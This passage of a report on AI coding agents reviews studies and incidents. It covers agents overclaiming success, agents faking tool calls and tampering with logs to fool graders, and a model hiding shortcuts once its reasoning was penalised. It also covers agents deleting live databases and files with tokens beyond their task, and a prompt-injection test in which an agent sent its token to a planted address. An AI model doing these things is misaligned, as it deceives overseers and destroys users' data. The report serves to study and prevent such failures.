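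Anthropic also examined its own staff's use of Mythos 5, a closely related model with restricted access. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of that part of the card, describes 886 real sessions and six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

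Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its purpose, for example by deleting a failing test. These behaviors overlap with false reporting, but an agent can cheat and openly report it, or work honestly but describe the work wrongly. The three companies' cards therefore do not provide a common measure for ranking their agents.

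### Why agents write false reports

One explanation concerns the rewards that models receive in training. Suppose a model faces a task it cannot finish. The grader awards 1 point if the task looks finished and 0.2 for an honest admission, and it deducts 1 point for a false claim that it catches. If it catches false claims with probability *p*, a false claim earns on average:

1 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = 1 − 2*p*

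The training favours false claims if the grader catches fewer than 40% of them, because a false claim then scores more on average than the 0.2 points given for an admission. If an admission scored 0.8 points, the grader would need to catch only 10%. OpenAI's training for Codex both rewarded admissions and penalised results that did not match the agent's actions.

OpenAI developed its first Codex model from o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Training also often assigns one score to a whole task, so if the code works but the report is partly invented, a high score can reinforce both.

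A model could learn to make false claims even if the grader never rewarded one. If the model can finish every training task, "finish the task and report it" and "report that the task is finished" earn the same reward. The model might learn either habit, and the difference would appear only on a later job that is too long or tedious to complete. Smyth and colleagues proposed both explanations but did not test them.

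Lost context is another possible cause. Compaction can remove the record of a failed test, and a lead agent may know a subagent's work only from its summary. The available data do not show how often this leads to false reports. Tang and colleagues attributed 4% of all complaints to lost context, but they could not determine the cause of about half of the misreporting cases from the logs. Lost context is unlikely to explain why files were left unopened in reviews that fit in the context window.

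Many false claims arise when agents infer more than their evidence supports. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a program failed because its database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". After a restart, the user got the same errors. The routine split its instructions into pieces and discarded every piece because each began with a comment. The agent had established that it had added the calls, but it reported the effect it expected them to have.

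### Error and deception

Both Yang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues compare what an agent wrote with its records. Neither group includes intent in its definitions. Deception would also require that the agent had information that its claim was false and made the claim to get the reader to believe it.

Suppose Ana's agent searches for the word "email", finds one copy of the faulty line, and reports that no other part of the website has the fault. The agent has made an error by concluding too much from one search. But if it had written in its reasoning that the text-message program contained a second copy, and that leaving this out would make the task look finished, that would be good evidence of deception. The report and the list of commands might look identical in both cases.

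Most published cases resemble the first version. The false claims about unopened files are harder to excuse, because the agent's context recorded which files it had opened. But a model can fail to use information in its context, so these claims do not establish intent either.

Some evidence suggests that models can knowingly make false statements. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, was more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knew were false when the company deploying it told it to. That finding was about honesty under pressure, not reports of work, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception.

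Smyth and colleagues also cite a more serious finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, some agents expected a grader to inspect their logs and tested ways to tamper with those logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

To check an agent's claim, a developer should first compare it with the log, whether the concern is error or deception. Unlike an agent that makes honest mistakes, a deceptive one might alter the log, so the environment should store it where the agent cannot write to it.

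### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that makes this comparison using OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the log up to that point, but none of the user's later complaints. It identifies each claim that the log could confirm or refute and looks for relevant evidence, guided by the four categories of false claim. For a claim of success, for example, it checks which parts of the task and which conditions the evidence covers. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason.

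The researchers compared it with a simpler baseline, in which the same model received the same material and a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts in the table are derived from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
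| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims found) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This average overstates how well the program detects unfaithful claims, because most claims are faithful and easy to recognise. It is more useful for a reviewer to know that about ten in eleven of the claims it flagged were unfaithful and that it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

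In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference, and the baseline did not. In another report, FaithDetector raised a false alarm over a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, and the file had not existed before, but the agent had not checked the folder afterwards.

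The researchers' own annotations served as the correct answers, and the test reports came from the same collection that had supplied the four categories. Both could make the results better than they would be in a private company with different tools. FaithDetector also checks claims only against the log. If a test was too weak to detect a fault and the agent accurately reported that it passed, FaithDetector will probably accept the claim.

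*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success when the final state of their environment showed that they had failed. In most of the simulated customer-service tasks, agents did this in 45% to 48% of their failures. The rate was only 3% for telecom tasks in which the customer could also act on the system. Among coding agents that explicitly reported a status in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, it was 75.8%. Language models asked to judge an agent's work do not always succeed either.

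Advani tested five language models as judges for detecting false successes, with five kinds of instruction. Their best AUROC on the customer-service tasks was 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case that isn't one, and guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to rely on confident closing language. A much simpler program, which weighs how often words occur, reached 0.83 on these tasks and 0.95 in AppWorld.

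FaithDetector's better results may come from checking each claim against specific evidence, though the two studies used different tasks, models and measures. The simple word-based program is faster. Advani recommends adapting such programs to each type of work and using them to choose which sessions to examine more closely. A team could run one on every report and compare only the suspicious reports with the log.

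### When penalties reduce disclosure

A detector could also be used to penalize false claims during training, but the model might then learn to evade the detector rather than stop making false claims. Yang and colleagues warn of this and cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results of agents' actions. It began to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

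*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related effect. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

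The finding concerns written reasoning, not work reports. A company may want to leave the reasoning alone so that it remains a useful source of information about the model, while a work report has to be accurate because people act on it. Still, a grader that penalizes any report that mentions a skipped test could have a similar effect, since the model could raise its score by continuing to skip the test without reporting it.

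Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. An evaluator would compare three reports on the same finished task: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one that hedges everything. All three would get the same score for the code, but only the accurate one would get full marks for reporting. The hedged report is included because an agent can avoid every false claim by claiming nothing. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had missed one. A good correction would name the missing place and keep the other six.

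## What happens when people review agents' pull requests?

Public GitHub projects keep a record of many decisions about whether to merge agents' pull requests. Most research on these decisions uses pull requests from 2025, when agents were considerably weaker than they are now, so the rates it reports describe that period better than the present.

### How often do projects accept agents' work?

An early study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), found encouraging results in 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of the pull requests that the same developers made without Claude Code. Of the merged Claude Code requests, 54.9% needed no revision, close to the 58.5% for the developers' other merged requests. When developers revised the agent's work, they most often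 fixed bugs.

Three studies covering several agents find lower merge rates on the whole. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 on which at least one person had commented. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only performance fixes, which are changes meant to make a program faster or less wasteful. Maintainers, the people who run a project, had merged or rejected 1,105 of these. The table shows the share that maintainers merged in each study, calculated from the published counts.

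| Agent | Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Requests with a human comment (Peralta and colleagues) | Performance fixes (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90% | 71% | 73% |
| Claude Code | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| Copilot | 69% | 59% | 50% |
| Cursor | 54% | 71% | 42% |
| Devin | 38% | 54% | 30% |
| All agents in the study | 77% | 63% | 57% |

The overall rates differ partly because the samples contain different mixes of agents. Codex wrote 64% of the pull requests in the Python sample but 37% of the performance fixes. The table is also not a reliable ranking of the agents, since Cursor ties for first in one column and is second to last in the other two.

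Acceptance rates depend heavily on who can merge the pull request. In Qi and colleagues' sample, developers who used Codex, Cursor or Claude Code opened pull requests from their own accounts and merged most of them themselves. Copilot, Devin and Jules used bot accounts, so somebody else had to accept their work. A developer who runs an agent personally can also discard a bad attempt before opening a pull request, which raises the agent's acceptance rate without making the agent better.

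Such developers often merge within minutes. Of 306 performance fixes that they merged themselves, 209 were merged within an hour, nearly all without a written comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a program that displays sound recordings, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store the results of some calculations so that zooming would not repeat them, but the new code never saved a value that it later checked, so the program still repeated them for ordinary recordings.

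Acceptance also varied by project. Maintainers who had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those who had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Maintainers of websites and reusable code libraries accepted more than two thirds of the fixes, compared with 40% for build tools. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than tasks that required a broad understanding of the project.

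Qi and colleagues also compared agents with people in five projects during the first half of 2025. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, almost all of them from Devin, and 80% of people's. Most of this gap came from people merging their own work without anyone's approval. The rates for merges by someone other than the author were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

In crewAI, one of the five projects, approval itself was harder for the agent to get. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, according to its description, duplicated text in a model's input. The pull request received an AI-written review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

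### What a merge or a rejection shows

Identical code can therefore be merged or rejected, so an acceptance rate is a poor measure of an agent's ability. Peralta and colleagues read 717 pull requests by hand to find out why maintainers merge or reject them. Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as broken code or failing tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the change or the discussion having gone quiet. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Maintainers may have found serious faults in some of these without writing them down, so agent failures account for at least 35.7% of the rejections.

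A merge also doesn't show whether other people helped. In 15.4% of the 364 merged requests in the sample, a reviewer either gave feedback that the agent acted on or added commits. Watanabe and colleagues' figure of 45.1% for revised requests is much higher, probably because it includes revisions by the developer who ran the agent. Products again differed widely. Reviewers had visibly helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but only one of Codex's 167.

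Running merged code gives the most direct evidence of whether it works. Qi and colleagues timed the code before and after each of 30 merged performance fixes, using the same operations and three sizes of input. At the largest size, 18 fixes made the code significantly faster and matched any number the agent had promised. Three improved it less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

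Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in a way the pull request did not mention. In a library that checks users' permissions, for example, the new version could refuse access that a user should have inherited from another role. The researchers chose fixes they could build and time without special equipment, so the proportions may not hold for performance fixes in general.

The accompanying tests would rarely have shown that a fix had failed to speed up the code. For 28 of the fixes, the tests could also run on the old code, and for 17 of these they passed. In another pull request, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a step that took about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix, so the test would still have passed if the step had become 2,000 times slower.

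The maintainers' decisions followed a pattern, however. Qi and colleagues showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and asked which it would accept without revealing the outcomes. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because that fix was easier to read and added less machinery. In the full sample, merged fixes also tended to replace existing code, while rejected ones more often added to it. This preference is sensible, since maintainers have to maintain new code for years. But reviewers can see in the diff how much code a fix adds, while they need a measurement to know how much faster it makes the code, and they asked for one in only 3% of rejections.

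### What happens to the code afterwards

If reviewers miss faults, later bug fixes should reveal some of them. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 public projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until it was changed or removed. Agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of people's, a difference that chance could easily explain. But corrections, mainly bug fixes, changed agents' lines 49% more often than people's. Six months after the merge, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. People made more than half of those fixes to agents' code.

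The size of this effect is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 5% to 112% more corrections. Xia and Miller identified corrections mostly by words in commit messages, such as "fix", and asked a language model about unclear cases. This mixed method closely matched one researcher's labels, but on only 100 commits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the same design to its own data from 215 projects and found that the result changed with the method used to identify corrections. Keyword rules alone agreed poorly with human judgements, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other.

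Even the simpler question of whether agents' code lasts as long as people's has no single answer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tried 88 defensible ways of analysing their data. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all of them. In 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, developers appeared to change Devin's code sooner than human code, but only if each line counted as independent evidence. Counting lines this way is misleading because one commit can rewrite a thousand of them at once. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

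Other measures of quality also conflict. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with as many from people and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less so. Using an automated scanner, Xia and Miller found 14% more possible security weaknesses per line in agents' code than in people's, and the difference was 51% for serious weaknesses. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which used earlier data and a different set of security warning signs, found fewer of them in agents' code, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords directly into the code. It also found that projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's.

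Complexity may build up even where individual changes look harmless. Xia and Miller cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, which eventually slowed the projects down.

On present evidence, agents' merged code does not need replacing much sooner than people's, but it may need more bug fixes. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's pull requests merged without review, agents' code changed about 6% faster relative to people's. This suggests that review makes a difference, but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so it does not prove that more review would have prevented the changes.

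### What reviewers look at and what they miss

Many pull requests from agents receive no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. It found that 71% of the agents' requests had been reviewed, but more than half of those had reviews only from AI tools. About 30% of all the agents' requests had a recorded review by a person, though people may have read others without commenting. About a quarter of the human comments were commands to the agent, such as asking it to try again, rather than observations about the code.

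The trend is also disputed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for people's requests. But in 40.1% of the agents' cases, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. If Ana misdescribes a bug to her agent and reviews the result, she is likely to repeat her mistake. The comparison with people's requests reverses depending on whether such a check counts as an independent review.

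Reviewers may also become less attentive with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

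Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload best explain why reviewers approved more and commented less over those months. But they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents were updated during that time, so better code could also explain the trend. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give reviewers equally faulty changes at the beginning and end of such a period.

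When people do comment, they mostly discuss the change itself. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had written instructions for using a function, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used another version in a file the agent had not touched. The question about the theatre's text-message reminders was a comment of this kind, but Farrag's program would have counted it only if the colleague had named a piece of code.

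Such comments were more common in larger projects, with the odds rising by about 35% for every tenfold increase in code files, at least up to medium-sized projects. A single change covers a smaller part of a large project, so more of the relevant code lies outside it. Farrag found a similar pattern in reviews of people's pull requests, so the weakness is not unique to agents. The count doesn't measure how often reviewers should have mentioned other code but didn't.

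Developers report that they are stricter with agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% wanted more evidence for an AI-written change than for a human one. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. They also relied less on test coverage and more on thinking through critical cases themselves. These answers describe intentions, and the quick merges on GitHub suggest that at least some developers behave differently when they are busy.

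### Do descriptions, tests and recordings help?

No experiment seems to have tested whether recordings make review faster or more accurate. Rahman, Alam and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of how people judge AI-generated code, and none of them measures this. The makers' evidence for recordings therefore comes from demonstrations and their own staff's experience.

The evidence on agent-written descriptions is observational. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded sooner and finished sooner when a pull request had a clearly structured description. Simpler changes may be both easier to describe clearly and quicker to review, so the structure itself may not have saved any time. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between the description and the code in 1.7% of pull requests,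 and these took 3.5 times as long to merge.

In Qi and colleagues' sample, maintainers accepted 55% of the performance fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that did not, so tests made no visible difference to acceptance. These rates don't show whether the tests helped reviewers find faults.

In an experiment described by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes, some of which were wrong. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether it was labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was complex. A team may therefore gain more by asking its agents for small, simple changes than by labeling their work as AI-generated.

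An experiment on recordings could follow the same plan. Researchers would give developers a mixture of correct and faulty changes, with a recording attached to a random half of the changes. They would compare how long reviews took and how many faults people found with and without a recording. The faults should include some that don't show on the screen, such as security holes.

### Review as a bottleneck

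An agent can write a pull request far faster than a person can understand it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites usage data from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request. It also mentions a project in which one developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as they had submitted without one in three years.

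*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Waiting can add much more time than this extra discussion. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Reviewers commented less in the later reviews, so the pull requests probably spent the extra hours in a queue.

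A small increase in pull requests can create a backlog that never clears. Suppose a volunteer maintains the time-zone package that Ana's website uses and has four hours a week for reviews, enough for 12 reviews of 20 minutes each. The volunteer can keep up with 10 new requests a week, but 15 would leave three unreviewed each week, or 78 after half a year. If each review also takes 24 minutes instead of 20, the volunteer can do only 10 a week, and the backlog after half a year is 130.

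Ana's team could respond by starting fewer agents, but a volunteer can't control how many pull requests strangers send. A stranger may have spent a minute on a pull request that takes the volunteer 20 minutes to review, even if the volunteer rejects it. Agarwal and colleagues found widespread concern about this in blog posts and online discussions, but those sources don't measure how much time volunteers lose.

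Maintainers can save time by closing pull requests without explanation. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 37% of rejections came within a day and without any human comment. The contributor learns nothing from such a rejection and may send another request with the same fault. Some projects have instead introduced rules for AI-assisted contributions, such as requiring contributors to disclose the use of AI.

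### Can AI reviewers take over?

Many teams now have a second model review each change before a person sees it. To measure how well this works, Shen and colleagues collected 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but stricter tests and a check by hand showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but they did not see the official fix or the messages of the agent that wrote the change.

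| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort | Average cost of a review across all efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

More effort helped, but even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong changes. These were hard to catch because each had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Without those 32, the study no longer shows a clear benefit from higher effort. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviews, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well such reviews work.

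False alarms were rarer. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct change in 27 of 315 reviews, or 8.6%. But correct changes are much more common in practice than in this sample. According to the stricter tests, about 167 in 1,000 agent-written changes to Django that pass the benchmark are wrong. At the study's average rates, an AI reviewer would catch 69 of these, miss 98, and reject about 71 of the 833 correct changes. Roughly half of its rejections would be mistaken, and 11% of the changes it accepted would be wrong, compared with 17% before the review.

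An AI reviewer's value depends on what happens after it rejects a change. A false alarm costs a few cents if the writing agent simply tries again, but if a person has to investigate each one, the reviewer adds to the work it was meant to reduce. In everyday projects, people seem to find much of the advice unhelpful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

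A more specific check can work better than a general review. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents 24 defective pull requests to repair, each with comments from GitHub's Copilot code review. The agents repaired about 40% with one model and 46% with another. They did significantly better when they received findings from a separate tool that checked for violations of set rules. Copilot had no instructions about those rules, so the comparison favours the specialised tool, but a team can write down its own rules in the same way.

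The writer and the reviewer may also have the same blind spots. Suppose a model misreads 10 requests in 100. A reviewer that catches half of these errors, and whose own mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would miss five. But if the reviewer is the same model, it might misread eight of those ten requests in the same way and catch one of the other two errors, missing nine. A high catch rate on errors from other sources would not reveal this problem.

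Shen and colleagues did not test models on their own code, so their results cannot show how large the effect is. They cite earlier research in which language models grading written answers tended to favour their own. A team could measure the effect by collecting faulty changes from one model and having both that model and one from another company review them. If the first model misses many more faults, the other is the better choice of reviewer, though models from different companies can still make the same mistake.

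## What has gone wrong when agents worked unattended?

Reviewing pull requests protects the shared code, but an agent also runs commands while it works. If a command deletes a database, the data is gone before there is a pull request to review.

Nobody knows how often unattended agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that ended well. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells software meant to prevent such damage. Individual cases are more useful than the total because they show what the agent had access to and what might have stopped it.

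### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service that builds and hosts software from plain-English descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, which should have prevented any change to the live system. But the agent could still delete data from the database, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it.

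When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission. It also told him he could not restore the database to an earlier state, but he then recovered the data. A false statement like this can do more harm than a false "all tests pass", because a user who believes it may give up on data that still exists.

Replit's chief executive announced three changes: separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The first is the most important because if the agent can reach only the development database, a mistaken command destroys only test data, which the team can create again.

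### A token with too much access

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

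To do so, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete storage. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion made through its API took effect immediately. An approval prompt in Cursor might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A developer could have approved the command without realising that the volume held live data.

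Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The two companies disagree about the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers and that Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the set-up process made it easy to create one with more access than the work required. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, although the deletion made backups look unavailable on its website. Railway eventually recovered all the data. It now delays deletions through the programming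 interface by 48 hours too, delays the deletion of backups, and plans to make each token's powers clearer.

Crane also blamed Cursor, whose documentation advertised protection against destructive commands. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and he published the response as a confession. But the model wrote it afterwards, as it would write any work report, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. One of the quoted rules prohibited destructive Git commands and did not mention databases.

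### A clean-up script that followed links

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses old data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told it to copy the files it needed, test its fixes on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well.

A Claude Code agent had to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the loss to a clean-up script written by the agent, which followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. The script removed about 55,550 files, including 48,218 working files; only some 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

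The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer could have asked to approve the script first, but that would have helped only if he had noticed that it treated junctions as folders. He learned of the loss from the agent, which told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The warning was useful because further work on a disk can overwrite deleted files that are still recoverable.

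Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't restore the files because the script had also deleted Git's stored copies of them. If the developer had pushed his work to another machine, the copy there would have survived. This account relies on his own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

Other losses have similar causes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server that held a finished season. An agent that cleans up after itself needs permission to delete some things, so the team has to decide in advance which ones.

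### Written rules and enforced limits

The agents at Replit and PocketOS, and the one that deleted the working files, all had written instructions that should have prevented the damage. Such instructions, like those in AGENTS.md, are text that the model usually but not always follows. An enforced limit works outside the model. If a token lacks permission to delete storage, Railway's server refuses a deletion request whatever the model outputs.

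An agent that usually obeys a rule is still likely to break it at least once if it has enough opportunities. For example, if an agent obeys a rule in 99 of 100 situations that give it a reason to break the rule, and each situation is independent, the chance of at least one violation over 200 such situations is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file, saved as AGENTS.md and its equivalents. Four coding agents worked on small programs with this file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

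Three of the agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, also faced four kinds of temptation:

- A service refused a request, and the documentation described a forbidden way around it.
- The agent's token did not work, but a more powerful one lay in another file, and the documentation mentioned a destructive command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token to an address that the task did not require.
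- A file recommended an unknown software package that the task did not need.

In these tests, the rules file included an extra rule against the forbidden action. In the first three tests, Dhuri could also place a gate between the agent and the service. The gate was an ordinary program that blocked every request on a fixed list and recorded the attempt.

With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request. In 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service seven times, and the service refused three of them. Claude Code made no forbidden requests with or without the gate.

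In one of the two attempts with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, one of them using an administrator's token from a backup file. OpenCode did not mention that the rules required a second person's confirmation until its final message, after the gate had blocked all seven requests.

The rules file may still have had some effect. In the tests with the more powerful token, which resemble what happened at PocketOS, OpenCode used the token successfully in all five runs without the file. With the file, it tried once, and the gate stopped it. Five runs are too few to be sure. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file always worked behind the gate in these tests, so the study can't show how often the rules alone would have failed.

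The gate can block only the requests that someone has listed in advance. A written rule such as "ask before you delete anything you did not create" can cover cases nobody foresaw, so a team needs both.

Agents can also misread a rule. One line in Dhuri's file required a unique-key check for payments and other operations that a program might repeat, so that a repeated request would not charge a customer twice. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the key where the task had not asked for it, and its pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

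In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete even though fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests passed because it had written them with the same reading of the rule as its code. But its first report on each of these programs mentioned the new key, so a reader could have corrected the mistake before the later steps built on it.

### Instructions from strangers

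An agent may also follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. Anyone who can add an issue to the theatre's repository could write an ordinary-looking complaint that includes a request meant for the agent. Web pages, software packages and error messages can carry such text too. This attack, called prompt injection, works because Ana's request and the stranger's text reach the model in the same input. Training makes the model less likely to obey the stranger, but nothing in the basic loop prevents it.

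In Dhuri's tests without the gate, agents contacted the planted address in 3 of 15 runs and sent their token in 2. They pointed out the suspicious instruction in 10 of the 15 runs, but this did not always stop them. In one run, OpenCode sent the token and then explained in its report why the request was questionable. A developer who returned an hour later would have seen this warning only after the token had leaked. These rates come from a few simple instructions, and a real attacker could try many versions.

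An injected instruction does serious damage only if the agent can reach something valuable and can also send, change or delete it. Ana's agent has to read issues, so her team should limit what else it can access and do. The team could give the agent a token that works only on test data and expires after the task, and allow connections only to listed sites. An attacker could still get the agent to write harmful code, so someone must review the pull request. Changes to AGENTS.md need particularly careful review because agents will read that file in every later task.

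### When nobody checks the whole program

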